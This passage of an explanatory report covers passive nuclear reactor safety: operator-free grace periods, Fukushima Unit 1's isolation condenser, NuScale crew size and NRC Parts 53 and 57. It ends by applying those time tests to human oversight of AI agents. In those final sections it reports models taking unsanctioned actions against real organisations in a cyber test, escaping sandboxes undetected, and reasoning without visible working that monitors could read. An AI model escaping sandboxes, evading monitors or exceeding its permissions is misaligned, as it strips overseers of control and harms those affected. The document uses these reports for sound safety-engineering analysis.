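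When the NRC commissioners approved the 1994 proposals, they added that a designer's plan for refilling the cooling water should depend on the particular design, not on the 72-hour figure alone. Taylor (1995) replied in *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* that a plant able to recycle its water might need no refilling equipment. The AP600 was designed to recycle its water using a condensate gutter, which is one reason the later doubts about lost condensate mattered.

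The 72-hour period suits some parts of the plant better than others. American criteria require the control room to be habitable throughout an accident, which the NRC usually takes to be 30 days. The passive designs protect the operators with bottled air, which keeps the room at slightly higher pressure than its surroundings so that radioactive air can't leak in. The bottles last 72 hours if the room leaks very little, and then someone has to connect more. Control rooms at operating plants typically leaked hundreds of cubic feet of air a minute, while the passive designs allowed for fewer than 20. The NRC staff also had reservations about limiting the room to five people for three days.

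### From the third day to the seventh

Westinghouse first proposed that after 72 hours the AP600 would rely on portable pumps, generators, air bottles, water and other outside supplies, with commercial suppliers identified in advance. The NRC staff rejected this, citing Hurricane Andrew, which hit the Turkey Point plant in Florida in August 1992. The plant had no reliable grid power for six and a half days. Every road to it was blocked at first, and fuel trucks could not get through for two days.

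Taylor (1996), in *Policy and Key Technical Issues Pertaining to the Westinghouse AP600*, argued that an owner could not guarantee that a supplier's pump would work, and that a town recovering from a disaster should not also have to look after a nuclear plant. The staff wanted the site to manage with its own equipment and supplies. After seven days, the owner could rely on deliveries of consumables such as diesel fuel. The commissioners approved this position in January 1997.

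The seven-day period has a better basis than the 72-hour one. Existing plants typically already had to store a week's diesel fuel, and the trucks reached Turkey Point with five days of that week left. But that was only one storm, and a large earthquake could close roads and bridges for longer.

The equipment needed for these four extra days is small. *Implementation of Staff Position in SECY-96-128* (Callan, 1997) lists it for the AP600, and the last column gives the functions of the corresponding AP1000 equipment.

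| Equipment | Approximate size | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Two diesel generators | 15 kilowatts each | Power for instruments, pumps and fans |
| Two pumps | 6.3 litres a second each | Refill the roof tank and the spent fuel pool |
| Four fans | 42 cubic metres of air a minute each | Cool the control room and instrument rooms |
| Tank at ground level | 1,325 cubic metres | Water for the pumps |

An emergency diesel generator at an older plant usually produces several thousand kilowatts because it has to drive large pumps. At the AP600, the pumps only have to lift water to the roof. By the decay-heat formula, its core of about 1,940 megawatts would boil off 2.5 litres of water a second at the end of the third day, so one pump is more than enough. Between the third day and the seventh, about 740 tonnes would boil off. The ground tank holds 1.8 times that, though some of its water may have to go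 to the spent fuel pool.

This equipment does not have to start quickly, so it need not start automatically, but it must survive whatever caused the accident. Callan's criteria covered earthquakes, floods and the winds of a category 5 hurricane, for which a design wind of 200 miles an hour was acceptable. The AP600's safety systems had to withstand winds of 300 miles an hour. The staff left tornadoes out of the criteria for this equipment, but the current review plan, NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Nonsafety Systems for Passive Advanced Light Water Reactors* (2014), includes them.

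### Special treatment for ordinary equipment

The pumps and generators in the table are not safety systems in the legal sense, and neither is almost any other powered equipment at an AP1000. The design-basis analysis generally gives them no credit. But the staff could not be certain how well the passive systems would perform, so they wanted some assurance that the ordinary equipment would be there too. They agreed with the industry on a procedure for selecting the equipment that matters. A non-safety item qualifies if the plant relies on it for any of five purposes:

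- meeting rules on events beyond the design basis, such as a complete loss of alternating-current power
- staying safe after 72 hours, or after an earthquake
- keeping the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years and of a large release below one in a million
- keeping the containment intact in a severe accident
- preventing powered systems from interfering with passive ones

For the third test, the designer repeats the plant's risk analysis assuming that the non-safety equipment for dealing with an accident always fails. NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, the agency's evaluation of the AP1000, reports that the plant missed the goal for large releases under this assumption. It met both goals once the analysts also credited the manual controls that let operators trip the reactor and open the passive systems' valves if the main protection system fails.

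The AP1000 needs no operator action for 72 hours in its design-basis analysis, but in its risk analysis it relies on operators to meet the NRC's goal. The results differ because the risk analysis includes accidents in which several things fail together. The plant's technical specifications, the strictest form of operating limit, include the manual controls.

Most of the other selected items have weaker rules, called short-term availability controls. These set how often the owner must test a generator or pump and how soon it must repair one that is out of order. An owner that misses the deadline does not have to shut the reactor down, though. The AP1000's certification rule refers to these controls by name.

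Westinghouse also looked for ways operators could interfere with the passive systems. For each possible mistake, it asked whether operators would have an opportunity to make it, what would prevent it, and whether the risk analysis already included it. The only credible mistake missing from the risk analysis involved a valve between the spent fuel pool's cooling system and a fuel transfer canal. Problems there would develop slowly.

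### Older plants after a blackout

A station blackout is the simultaneous loss of the grid and the plant's own emergency generators. Since 1988, section 50.63 of the NRC's regulations has required every American plant to be able to cool its core through a blackout of a specified length. This coping time depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often its grid connection fails and how long the grid usually takes to come back. NRC guidance gives values of 2, 4, 8 or 16 hours, and most plants have 4 or 8. Owners can also install an extra power source of a different kind.

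During those hours, an older pressurised water reactor typically depends on a pump driven by the plant's own steam, and on batteries for its instruments and controls. Operators often have to switch off less important equipment to make the batteries last. If power doesn't return in time, the plant has no further installed means of cooling.

The passive designs have much longer coping times but weaker power supplies. The electricity companies required only one grid connection during operation, where older plants have two, and accepted emergency generators less reliable than those at existing plants. Taylor warned in 1994 that this could make blackouts more frequent. On the figures in the Levy draft, an AP1000 would lose the grid about once in eight years, and both generators would fail in one of 48 such losses, so it would have a blackout about once in 400 years. Accepting weaker power supplies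 in return for longer coping times is reasonable only if the plants can actually go 72 hours without operator action.

The blackout at Fukushima Daiichi lasted for days. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plant owners to prepare for a blackout of unlimited length, and in 2019 it made the requirement permanent in section 50.155 of its regulations. Owners plan in three stages. The plant first relies on its installed equipment. Staff then connect portable pumps and generators, which the owner keeps on site in a place that should be safe from earthquakes and floods. Finally, heavier equipment arrives from industry depots near Memphis and Phoenix, which are supposed to deliver it to any American plant within about 24 hours.

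Under these plans, an older plant may rely on outside help after one day, while an AP1000 must do without it for seven days. This is because the seven-day rule is part of the design basis, which uses conservative assumptions, while section 50.155 covers events beyond the design basis. The older plant also needs people much sooner. If its batteries last eight hours and a crew needs five to clear debris, move a generator and connect it, the margin is three hours. Someone has to check the five-hour estimate as they would for any other time-critical action. At an AP1000, the same job would not be needed until after three days.

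### How Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 lost its passive cooler

A passive cooler works only while its valves are open. Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, a boiling water reactor from 1971, had two isolation condensers, which worked much like the AP1000's heat exchanger. Steam from the reactor rose into tubes in a tank of water, condensed and ran back by gravity. The operators or the automatic controls had to open a single valve to start each condenser.

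| Time on 11 March 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake strikes and the reactor trips |
| 14:52 | Both condensers start automatically |
| About 15:03 | Operators close both, because the reactor is cooling faster than the permitted 55°C an hour |
| About 15:17 to 15:34 | Operators open and close one condenser several times to control the pressure |
| About 15:37 | The tsunami knocks out alternating-current power, and battery power fails at about the same time |
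| 18:18 | Some indicator lights come back and show two valves closed; operators open them and see steam |
| 18:25 | The steam stops, and operators close one valve again |
| 21:30 | Operators reopen the valve |

The operators were following their procedures when they closed the condensers, and they expected to be able to reopen the valve whenever they needed to. It happened to be closed when the tsunami arrived. British guidance recommends a lock that keeps a safety system running while the protection signal persists, but this would not have stopped the operators, because the high pressure that had started the condensers had since fallen.

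The valve logic made things worse by signaling the condensers' valves to close as the batteries failed. The condensers stood outside the containment, so a broken pipe there would have released radioactive steam into the building. To prevent this, a circuit closed the valves on each condenser's pipes if it detected a break, and the designers had arranged for a loss of the circuit's battery power to have the same effect. As the batteries failed, any valve that still had power for its motor therefore began to close. Some probably stopped partway when their own power failed.

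For nearly three hours, the operators had no lights to show which valves were open. Hardly anyone at the plant had ever seen the condensers run. Staff outside had noticed some steam at the vent in the afternoon, and the managers in the site's emergency centre took it to mean that a condenser was working. They did not find out that the crew had closed the valve again at 18:25. A water gauge later wrongly showed a level above the top of the fuel, which reinforced their belief. So the managers were slow to treat Unit 1 as the most urgent of the damaged reactors.

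The crew closed the valve at 18:25 because they feared that the tank had run dry, but it was still about 65% full when the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, inspected it in October 2011. By 18:25 the error may have made little difference, because the company's analysis suggests that the water had dropped below the top of the fuel shortly before 18:18 and that damage began before 19:00. To prevent the damage, the condenser would have had to run during the first three hours, when nobody knew that it was off.

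### No action and no knowledge

Once it was running, the isolation condenser needed no operator action until its tank needed refilling. But operators had to know whether it was running, because it could be off without their noticing and would not restart itself. Operators can do without that knowledge only if a cooler returns to its working state by itself after the power fails, whatever state it was in before.

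| | Fukushima isolation condenser | AP1000 heat exchanger |
|---|---|---|
| Running, with power | Keeps cooling | Keeps cooling |
| Control power fails | Valves receive a signal to close | Outlet valves open |
| Operators had closed the outlet before power failed | Stays closed | Outlet valves open |
| Operators had closed the inlet before power failed | Stays closed | Stays closed |

The AP1000's designers could let the outlet valves open on a loss of power because the whole heat exchanger is inside the containment. A broken tube or pipe there does not release steam outside, so they did not need a circuit that closes all the valves whenever it cannot rule out a leak. At Fukushima, a loss of power raised two dangers, a leak outside the containment and a loss of cooling, and the valve logic protected against the leak.

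The last row of the table shows a remaining weakness of the AP1000. The exchanger's inlet valve is motor-operated and normally open. This kind of valve stays in position when it loses power, so if someone had closed it beforehand, the exchanger would not start. Automatic depressurization and the gravity-fed water supply would then have to cool the core, which they can do even if no one knows the valve is closed.

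Operators at an AP1000 still need to be sure that the heat exchanger is really working before they intervene to block the release of pressure on the first day. This is the judgement that went wrong at Unit 1. If a false reading leads them to block the release, they remove the backup for the heat exchanger. The displays they use for this decision run on batteries for the first 72 hours, and then on small diesel generators that someone has to start.

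## Reactors whose safety case credits no operator action

The AP1000's design-basis analysis credits no operator action for three days, but the plant still has a conventional control-room crew. NuScale Power, an Oregon company, used a similar analysis to argue that three people could run 12 reactors from one control room. Its plant has up to 12 small pressurised water reactors, called modules, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity in the first version the NRC approved.

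No design-basis accident at a NuScale plant requires a credited operator action. In *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that operators don't have to intervene for 72 hours and can easily trip a module and leave it to passive cooling. NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), which includes the NRC staff's evaluation, identifies only two important operator actions, both for beyond-design-basis accidents in which several safety systems have failed. One operator can carry out either action from the control room, after a clear signal and with plenty of time. The company did not name the actions in the plan, arguing that only these characteristics affect staffing levels.

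### Three people for twelve reactors

American rules on crew size were not written for such a plant. They require a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, which would mean up to 12 operators for NuScale, and their table of minimum crews covers at most two reactors per control room. The table below compares crews made up of senior operators, who may direct others, and operators, who may only work the controls.

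| Plant | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Three reactors sharing a control room (the committee's reading of the existing rules) | 2 | 4 |
| NuScale's first proposal, 12 modules | 3 | 3 |
| NuScale's revised plan, 12 modules | 2 | 1 |

The NRC accepted the six-person crew when it reviewed the design, and it accepted the three-person crew in May 2021. To test the smaller crew, NuScale ran two teams through three new scenarios in a simulator of the 12-module control room.

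| Scenario | What made it hard |
|---|---|
| 1 | One module suffers core damage that the crew cannot prevent |
| 2 | A module has a severe accident of a kind that can happen at low power or shutdown, while other events occupy the crew on a second module |
| 3 | One event affects every module, and the crew has to shut down all the affected ones by hand |

The participants had worked in an earlier test of the same control room and then had 30 more hours of simulator training. That training included only three of the 20 events in the scenarios.

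Both teams finished every task that had a time limit, with time to spare. The one unfinished task was administrative, and they had put it aside to deal with an upset. NuScale measured workload with a NASA questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and the averages for the three positions ranged from 10 to 28. A supervisor gave the highest single score, 80 for frustration, in a scenario where core damage was unavoidable. Participants averaged 97% on questions about the state of the plant.

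These are good results, but the test was small. A three-person crew that failed one such run in ten would still succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. The test was also easier than the plan in one respect: all three people started in the control room, whereas the plan lets one be anywhere on site. NRC staff asked about this and accepted the answer that nothing urgent would depend on the third person. That answer is reasonable for the accidents in the analysis, but it makes the staffing decision depend on the analysis as much as on the test.

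### Doing without the technical adviser

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every plant to have a shift technical advisor on duty from January 1980. The advisor, who has an engineering degree or the equivalent, assesses accidents and advises the supervisor. NuScale's smaller crew has no such post. The company found that most of the advisor's 32 tasks duplicated the supervisor's oversight, so it dropped those and gave the rest to the crew.

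At a large reactor, the adviser periodically checks several instruments to confirm that each critical safety function, such as core cooling, is still working. NuScale's displays do this automatically and continuously, and there are fewer functions to check. The second senior operator can also question the supervisor's decisions. The NRC staff accepted these substitutes.

The duplication argument is weaker than the one from better displays, because an independent check is supposed to duplicate someone else's work. The second senior operator is also less independent than an adviser, because the operator works the controls as part of the crew. At Three Mile Island, the operators shared a wrong belief about the water level, and someone outside the crew would have been better placed to question it.

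The advisory committee agreed that three people were enough, but said the plan was a major departure from decades of regulation and could set a precedent. It recommended adding independent engineering expertise while the first plant starts up and rises to full power, until operators have experience with several modules. It also warned that the computer-driven interface could make operators overconfident, and wanted drills to include partial, confusing failures of the interface as well as complete ones.

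The approval applies only if the plant credits no operator action in design-basis events and the important actions beyond the design basis remain few and simple. More powerful modules could affect both conditions, since more heat leaves less time to act. NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the staffing plan among the approved reports for NuScale's later, more powerful design. A plant owner who wants to use the plan must still show that the conditions hold.

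### Seventy-two hours in a boiling water reactor

The BWRX-300 is a boiling water reactor that produces about 300 megawatts of electricity. According to GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025), part of the company's submission to British regulators, design-basis accidents require no operator action for 72 hours. That is 144 times the thirty minutes in the British principles. The company also claims that during these accidents operators don't have to monitor critical safety functions to support early actions or emergency planning decisions.

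The design gives most tasks to separate automatic systems:

| Situation | What responds |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | Automatic control of power, pressure and water level, supervised by operators |
| Early departure from normal | Anticipatory protection system, which can trip or block equipment |
| Design-basis accident, first 72 hours | Primary protection system and passive cooling |
| Failure of the primary protection system | Diverse protection system |
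| After 72 hours | Staff, with whatever equipment is available |

Like Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, the BWRX-300 has isolation condensers, and someone eventually has to refill their pool. The decay-heat formula implies that a core of about 870 megawatts would boil away some 400 tonnes of water in the first 72 hours. After that, a small pump could supply the 1.1 or so litres a second needed, and staff would have had three days to find one.

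If power or control signals fail, some of the BWRX-300's components move to a safe position and others stay where they are. Somebody has to make sure beforehand that the components that don't move are already in the right position.

The accident analysis also has gaps. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.5* (2025) covers the most demanding reactor faults at power and one fuel-handling accident, but omits accidents with core damage and faults in the spent fuel pool. The 72-hour claim is therefore best supported for a reactor running at power, although people do much more of the work when the reactor is open and they are moving fuel.

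### Part 53 and the two classes of plant

An owner using NuScale's three-person crew under the older American rules needs exemptions from the requirements for staffing and for training technical advisors. Mondaq's *Navigating nuclear what Part 53 previews for future rulemakings* describes a more direct route in Part 53, a new, optional set of licensing rules for reactors of any type. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

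Part 53 divides plants into two classes, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* calls self-reliant-mitigation and interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities. To be self-reliant, a plant has to meet five conditions in section 53.800:

1. It meets the safety performance criteria without crediting human action.
2. Its risk analysis also meets the required criteria without human action.
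3. No function required for safety relies on a credited human action.
4. Credible human errors cannot disable its safety features, and nobody has to operate them by hand if equipment fails.
5. No human action is important to its defence in depth, meaning its successive layers of protection.

Plants that don't qualify as self-reliant are interaction-dependent. The conditions for self-reliance are much stricter than the requirement that a design-basis analysis credit no operator actions. NuScale's plant might not qualify, depending on whether it still meets the risk criteria and has enough layers of protection without its two important operator actions. The AP1000 would probably fail the second condition, because its risk analysis had to include manual controls to meet an NRC goal.

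The five conditions also contain no time limit. Qualifying under section 53.800 depends on whether the plant relies on operators at all, rather than on whether they have ten minutes, thirty minutes or three days, as under older rules. A plant where someone must refill a pool on the fourth day could therefore have trouble qualifying, unless the accident analysis ends before then or the NRC doesn't count such a late task as a credited action.

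The class determines what kind of licence operators need and how the owner justifies their number, as the Code of Federal Regulations sets out:

| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The NRC licenses each operator individually, for six years | A general licence covers anyone employed to work the controls who follows its conditions |
| Training and examinations | The NRC approves the programme and reviews each initial examination in advance | The owner runs a programme that the NRC has approved |
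| Crew size | Human factors analysis must show that the crew can maintain the safety functions | Enough people to monitor fuelled reactors continuously, with someone always responsible |

Operators at a self-reliant plant still need training under a general licence, because they must understand the plant's data, assess emergencies, shut down the reactor, send people to work on equipment and notify the authorities. Each year the owner must give the NRC the operators' names, and the agency can suspend an individual's licence.

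Both classes must also make engineering expertise available to the crew in all plant conditions, for situations that procedures and training don't cover. The expert must know the plant and have a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. This keeps part of the technical adviser's role without requiring a separate post.

In an emergency, a senior operator or a generally licensed operator may approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and no adequate permitted action is apparent. The regulation gives this authority to a person because an automatic system follows its programmed rules.

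### Remote and autonomous operation

NRC's *Part 53* lists reduced staffing and remote operations among the features of the new rules. Licensed operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location", which the wording does not limit to a control room beside the reactor. At a self-reliant plant, they must also be able to receive operating data and promptly send staff to the equipment.

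If the communication link to a remotely operated reactor fails, operators might lose both their readings and their means of shutting the reactor down. A designer could make the reactor trip automatically when the link is down for more than a set time. At a plant with good passive cooling, the main consequence of a trip would be lost production.

Part 53 also allows load following, in which the reactor automatically changes its output in response to outside signals. The plant must be able to block an unsafe demand immediately, such as a signal from a factory's control system for more power while one of the reactor's pumps is out of service. An operator can do this, but so can an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits.

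A second set of rules, Part 57, would go further for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC proposed it on 1 May 2026 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). According to NRC slides, a reactor's eligibility would depend on two entry criteria and six design attributes, not its power.

According to NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include design features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. Where operator action is not critical to safety, they could also propose their own fitness-for-duty programmes, which cover matters such as drug and alcohol testing. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine.

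*Part 57*, a commentary by Devanney, welcomes the proposal's treatment of staffing but criticises other parts of it. A plant could count as "operator independent" if it needed no operator action to keep the radiation dose outside it below 10 millisieverts. Devanney writes that the NRC could, in theory, approve a plant with no staff on site.

Public comments closed on 15 June, and the rule was not final by late October. On 22 October the NRC finalised a separate rule that lets applicants use data from government demonstration reactors. The agency called this its first major change to reactor regulations since President Trump ordered faster reviews in May 2025, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026). Part 57 would carry out part of the same order. Part 53 may change too, because the NRC's proposed overhaul of the older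 licensing rules would amend it to match.

### Should staffing follow credited actions?

NuScale argues that once a single operator can easily perform the few important actions, adding more operators does not improve the chance of success. The simulator results support this for the actions tested. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis that favours the new rules, adds that operator requirements written for large plants can become a main source of cost and complexity for small or more autonomous ones.

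In an invented example, keeping two posts filled around the clock takes ten people at $200,000 each a year. At a 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 95% of the time, they add about $0.24 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At a 5-megawatt plant they add $48, which could make the reactor uneconomic. If these staff have no safety task, the owner gets very little protection for that money.

Supporters can also point to experience. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* traces the proposed microreactor rule to decades of running and overseeing university and research reactors. But it acknowledges that whether the rule works will depend partly on the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation. Research reactors are useful evidence about low-consequence designs, but less useful for unattended designs, because people normally work beside research reactors.

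The argument for keeping more people is that an accident could happen that the analysis left out. The NRC's commissioners wrote in 1989 that the technical adviser had "proven to be a worthwhile addition" by assessing accidents independently. The advisory committee's letter on NuScale had a separate paper attached, by committee member Dennis Bley, on the adviser's value. The NRC's human factors review of NuScale found that automation keeps the workload manageable across 12 modules but may create new kinds of error. The staff thought that NuScale had dealt with this risk appropriately.

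Past accidents support both sides. Crews at Browns Ferry in 1975 and Davis-Besse in 1985 kept their reactors safe by improvising or repairing failed equipment. At Three Mile Island, operators turned a manageable leak into a core melt. Having more operators can mean more chances to either rescue the plant or interfere with it. The fourth condition for a self-reliant plant addresses interference by requiring safety features that credible human errors cannot disable. If a plant meets that condition, extra operators can do little harm, and the main argument against them is cost.

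The industry wanted more freedom on this point. In slides on the final rule, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026) listed defence in depth among the matters that the NRC had not clarified in a way that provided flexibility. An analyst could call almost any useful operator action a layer of protection, so few plants would be self-reliant if the fifth condition were read broadly. A narrow reading could let an owner drop a useful human backup simply because the calculations met the limits without it.

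Loss of skill is harder to assess from the NuScale tests, because the participants had recently trained for 30 hours. A working crew might go years without a serious upset. Part 53 addresses this with programmes to maintain proficiency and, at interaction-dependent plants, examinations at least every 24 months. The misreading of steam at Fukushima Daiichi suggests that, for rare tasks, crews need to practise recognising the plant's condition as well as working the controls.

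Running several reactors could give crews more practice at common upsets. If each module tripped once every two years, a 12-module plant would have six trips a year, and each of five rotating crews would handle about one. At a single reactor with the same trip rate, a crew would handle one every ten years. But neither crew is likely to face the multiple failures that require NuScale's two important actions, so both would have to practise those actions in a simulator.

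The two sides mainly disagree about how often events the analysts missed will occur. This rate can be estimated gradually from operating experience, but not from the plant's own risk analysis. That favours the advisory committee's recommendation to start with extra engineering support and remove it later. The owner should not remove it too quickly, though, because even ten years of running 12 modules without such an event would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with one every 40 module-years, or about one every three years at the plant.

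## Whether AI oversight can use the same division of time

Companies that run AI agents also have to decide how much to rely on people. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by running commands, using other programs and sending messages. A company may have someone watch the agent and stop it if it goes wrong, but that person can't prevent harm that happens faster than they can respond.

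Nuclear practice suggests a precise test. For each fault, the company could count a person as a safeguard only if

R + m ≤ L − A − E

The right-hand side is the time available, as in the American time tests. L is now the time at which the harm passes an acceptable limit, A is the time of the first alarm, and E is how long a stop takes to work. R is the time within which 95% of people complete the response in trials, and m is a margin for whatever the trials leave out. If a fault fails the test, the company needs an automatic safeguard or a system in which the harm takes longer to reach the limit. The person may still act sooner, as reactor operators may, but the company gets no credit for it.

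The test is unnecessary if the agent has to wait for approval before it acts, because the harm cannot start in the meantime. The limit is then the reviewer's workload. If an agent makes 600 requests in an eight-hour shift, one reviewer has 48 seconds for each. A reviewer who needs three minutes to understand each request can properly check only 160. Approval also has to come before any irreversible action, because a request made afterwards is "notification rather than control", according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents.

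### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear safety

Researchers have borrowed a good deal from nuclear regulation, mostly its institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes research on the NRC's structure and powers, nuclear liability law and the reporting of accidents and near misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists engineering tools from fields such as nuclear safety, including redundant defences and safety buffers.

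*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) recommends detecting a problem and then reacting to it where there is "sufficient time to intervene". For faster hazards, it recommends early detection with a planned, almost immediate response. This is roughly the nuclear division between manual and automatic action, but the paper offers no way to work out how much time is sufficient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats time as one of four things a reviewer needs, along with usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome.

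We found no proposal to apply the nuclear time limits themselves to AI agents. The comparison below is therefore our own, and none of these authors has endorsed it.

### Listing the faults and calculating the time to harm

A reactor's safety case starts from a list of initiating events. The list is never complete, but physics limits what can go wrong, and analysts can group many causes under one effect, such as loss of coolant. Gutfraind and Bier doubt that anyone can list the risks of systems built on language models, especially when someone is trying to misuse them.

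A company can learn more by listing what the agent's permissions allow it to do, whatever its reasons for doing it might be. An agent that can only read and edit one database can delete records, corrupt them or copy them into the wrong place. The list for an agent with open internet access would be long. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests, which removes the fault instead of trying to predict when it will occur.

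The time to harm is harder to transfer. An engineer can calculate when a tank will run dry because decay heat follows a known curve, but an agent has no equivalent curve. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents may work at superhuman speed and scale, with several of them interacting. Engineers can, however, cap payments per hour or records deleted per second. Such a cap limits how fast the harm can grow, whatever the agent is trying to do, just as a pipe's diameter limits flow.

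The timing of the first alarm matters as much as the agent's speed. Companies commonly use a second AI model to monitor the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. This reasoning can give a warning before the agent acts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For models tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes at most. If an agent can plan more of a task without writing anything down, the first sign of trouble may be the harmful action itself, and the person overseeing it loses the time a warning would have given.

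### Stopping safely

Reactor designers know in advance what the protective action will be, such as inserting the rods, starting the pumps or isolating a pipe. For AI agents, the obvious equivalents are to block a command, withdraw the agent's access or shut the agent down. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend preparing such measures in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), their voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It calls for an automatically enforced policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and for mechanisms to "rapidly" block or terminate an agent. A nuclear reviewer would ask for "rapidly" to be defined in seconds.

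An agent is in one respect easier to stop than a reactor, because a stopped program does nothing further, while a reactor keeps producing decay heat after shutdown. However, the system the agent was working on may not be safe to leave as it is. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer accounts to a new database can leave some accounts in both places and others in neither. If the agent was controlling a pump or adjusting a patient's medicine, something else has to take over at once.

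Gutfraind and Bier suggest that software could respond to an anomaly by entering "a safe state such as human intervention". In nuclear terms, handing over to a person isn't a safe state, because the system still needs a grace period long enough for that person to respond.

Automatic responses also take time. *AIR* (2026) describes software that detects incidents in an agent's work and repairs the damage. Its checks took a small fraction of the agent's running time, but its responses typically took about as long as the agent's work because the software had to restore the agent's environment. A designer would have to include that delay in E.

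### Independent safeguards

A reactor's protection system is separate from its ordinary controls, and designers look for anything that could disable both. An AI monitor may lack this independence if its developer trained it on data similar to that used for the agent it watches. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how safety techniques can fail together. Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action once in 10,000, but if the second also misses half of the actions the first misses, the rate rises to one in 200.

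AISI's tests give some idea of how well a monitor can catch a model escaping from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网科技, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The new model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex steps. The test was deliberately hard and had safeguards off, so these percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Still, a regulator would hardly credit a monitor with that record as the only protection against a fast fault.

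Fixed limits are easier to credit. If a database blocks large deletions from the agent's account, that protection doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model. But an agent, unlike cooling water, can search for weaknesses in the limits. The American agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigured security controls frequently.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from nuclear history. It argues that Chernobyl taught engineers not to rely on external safety devices to control an inherently unsafe reactor, and that developers should likewise train good values into a model from the start. The aim is reasonable, but reactor designers kept external protection when they improved the reactors. Even the AP1000 has instruments and logic that open its passive cooling valves.

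The closest match to reactor practice is *GURU* (2026), a proposal for running critical plants with AI. The system simulates about 100 variations of each control action before sending the command to the equipment. If the action would break a hard limit, a conventional protection system takes over and alerts the human supervisor. The supervisor can help, but the plant's safety doesn't depend on how quickly they respond.

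### Timing the people

Nothing comparable to the Oak Ridge tests of reactor crews has turned up for people who supervise AI agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that tests of oversight measure detection, time, mental workload and the quality of the intervention, not just whether an approval button exists. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that supervisors need the authority, skill and willingness to step in. A junior engineer may hesitate to stop a profitable system for fear of the cost, as a reactor operator might.

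This gap should be the easiest to close. A software company can stage a fault in a copy of its system at three in the morning and time whoever is on call. This is much cheaper than running a full-scope reactor simulator, and a large company could collect the 59 trials needed for a 95th percentile within months. The American agencies already recommend drills, and AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, suggests a "forced error mode" that tests whether supervisors trust a system too readily. Recording response times in either exercise would add almost no cost.

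### An agent in a production database

The following case and its times are invented. An online shop uses an agent to maintain its live database of customers' orders. The agent tries to delete some old test orders, but its command also matches real ones, which are deleted at 2,000 a second. Staff could rebuild up to 300,000 orders from payment records, and the deletion passes that limit after 150 seconds. An alarm sounds after 10 seconds of continuous deletion, and a stop command takes 5 seconds to work.

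In unannounced drills, 95% of the on-call engineers find the problem and send the right command within 16 minutes. The company doubles this to allow a margin, as the NRC's panel advised for fires, so it counts a person as a safeguard only if they have at least 32 minutes to respond.

| Design or fault | Harm passes the limit | Alarm and recovery delay | Time available | Can the company count the engineer? |
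|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion at 2,000 orders a second | 2 min 30 s | 15 s | 2 min 15 s | No |
| Deletion capped at 150 a second | 33 min 20 s | 15 s | 33 min 5 s | Yes, with about a minute to spare |
| Deleted orders stay recoverable for a day | 4 hours | 20 min 10 s | About 3 h 40 min | Yes |
| Agent emails customer records to an outsider | Immediately | Not applicable | None | No |

In the third row, the limit becomes the time at which the warehouse would miss the day's deliveries, instead of the permanent loss of orders. Restoring the orders takes 20 minutes. Keeping deleted records for a day has the same effect as a larger water tank. It allows enough time for the engineer to be a credible safeguard without anyone having to act faster.

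The company could instead have the database cancel any deletion of more than 1,000 orders, which would take effect after half a second. The limit should also cover the total number of orders deleted each hour. The engineer would then have as long as needed to decide whether the deletion was right, and the agent should not be able to lift the limit in the meantime.

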